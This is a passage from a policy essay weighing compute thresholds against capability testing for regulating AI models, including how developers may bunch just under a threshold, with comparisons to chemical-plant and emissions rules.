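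A developer could still avoid the test, or weaken it by using simple prompts, skipping fine-tuning, or giving the model one attempt at each task. If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Pistillo and colleagues report that many methods of improving a finished model help as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and some help more than a 20-fold increase. Two honest testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Developers would have a reason to choose the weaker test, just as they do to choose assumptions that lower a compute estimate.

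Testing also comes late. By the time a developer has a model to test, it has paid for the training, and employees may already be using the model or someone may have stolen it. A developer can estimate compute before training, so a rule with a compute threshold can require security measures before the model exists. Testing preliminary versions during training can give some warning, but the final version may have abilities they lacked.

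Regulators could do some of the testing themselves. The European Commission's AI Office now has that power, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Such testing makes it harder for a developer to understate results, but the office needs skilled staff and can't test every model.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) suggests a cutoff based on rank, where extra scrutiny applies to models in the top percentiles of regularly updated benchmarks. Lawmakers wouldn't have to keep changing the number. But a developer couldn't be sure in advance whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on what competitors released. The rule would also cover the same share of models no matter how many were dangerous.

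### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two AI governance researchers, argued in 2024 that training compute is the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Pistillo and colleagues make a similar case, adding that others can check compute after training and that large runs are so expensive that a high threshold spares universities and small companies. In both accounts, the threshold only decides whom to examine, and the results should determine what happens next.

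Sara Hooker, who headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in an essay that Cohere's paper summarises. Better data, training methods and model designs can raise capability without more compute. For example, Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters.

The comparison of Llama-3 8B with Falcon 180B is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion. By the standard formula, Falcon took only about five times as much compute. Llama is also the newer model, so the comparison mostly shows how quickly training methods improved. Hooker's broader point still holds, since a fivefold difference can easily put the weaker model above a compute threshold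 and the stronger one below it.

Her other main objection is that a more capable model isn't necessarily riskier. Cohere's paper compares using a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage, when the same wattage is harmless in a refrigerator and dangerous in a live wire. A small model that summarises patients' medical notes can do more harm than a large one that searches historical archives. Compute thresholds can't address risks that depend on how people use AI, but they don't have to if other rules cover those uses, as the EU's separate rules for high-risk systems do.

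Specialised models are a harder case for defenders of compute thresholds because they can need very little training compute. Pistillo and colleagues describe MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers repurposed to search for toxic molecules. It found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but according to Cohere's paper, a developer could avoid it by keeping the share of biological data down.

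Both sides agree that lawmakers have to update fixed thresholds, but whether to raise or lower them depends on the law's purpose. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that pace, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take a tenth as much in two and a half years. The threshold should rise as the most advanced models grow if the aim is to monitor those models because nobody knows what they can do, but it should fall if the aim is to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability. A single compute threshold can't serve both aims for long, which is a good reason to use capability tests for known dangers and compute thresholds for unknown ones.

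### When bunching is acceptable

Bunching may be a reasonable outcome when reducing the regulated quantity also reduces the hazard, especially if the plant makes a large cut. If a plant lowers the counted quantity but not the hazard, it avoids the duties without making people nearby any safer. The cold store that trims its ammonia to 9,950 pounds falls between these cases because it reduces the hazard only slightly.

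Small cuts in training compute look more like the cold store. By the formula used earlier for fine-tuning, a developer that trims 4 percent of its compute to stay under the European threshold gets a model with about 0.6 percent more prediction error. Even modest safety work would probably have reduced the risk by more than that. A developer that cuts down to the threshold from three times that amount gets about 18 percent more error, which could be a real reduction in capability. But error is an imperfect guide, because particular abilities can appear suddenly. Pistillo and colleagues cite arithmetic in the models that led to GPT-3, where performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

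The harm also depends on where the cutoff is. Suppose a regulator raises it from 100 to 120 tons. The duty then applies to 800 fewer plants, and plants save $160 million a year overall. Total tonnage doesn't change, because growth at plants that had shrunk to stay under 100 tons offsets the cuts at plants that now shrink to 119. But the duty covers 98,800 fewer tons. If it made each ton 25 percent safer, the change adds as much hazard as 24,700 unregulated tons. Raising the cutoff is then worthwhile only if an unregulated ton causes less than about $6,500 of harm a year.

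A higher threshold is easier to defend when most of the hazard comes from a few large firms, as in California's carbon market, where exempt facilities produced only 1.5 percent of emissions in 2020. The old lead thresholds were harder to defend because they seem to have missed about 16 percent of reported releases. The share of AI risk from models below the compute thresholds is unknown, and it could grow as training becomes more efficient.
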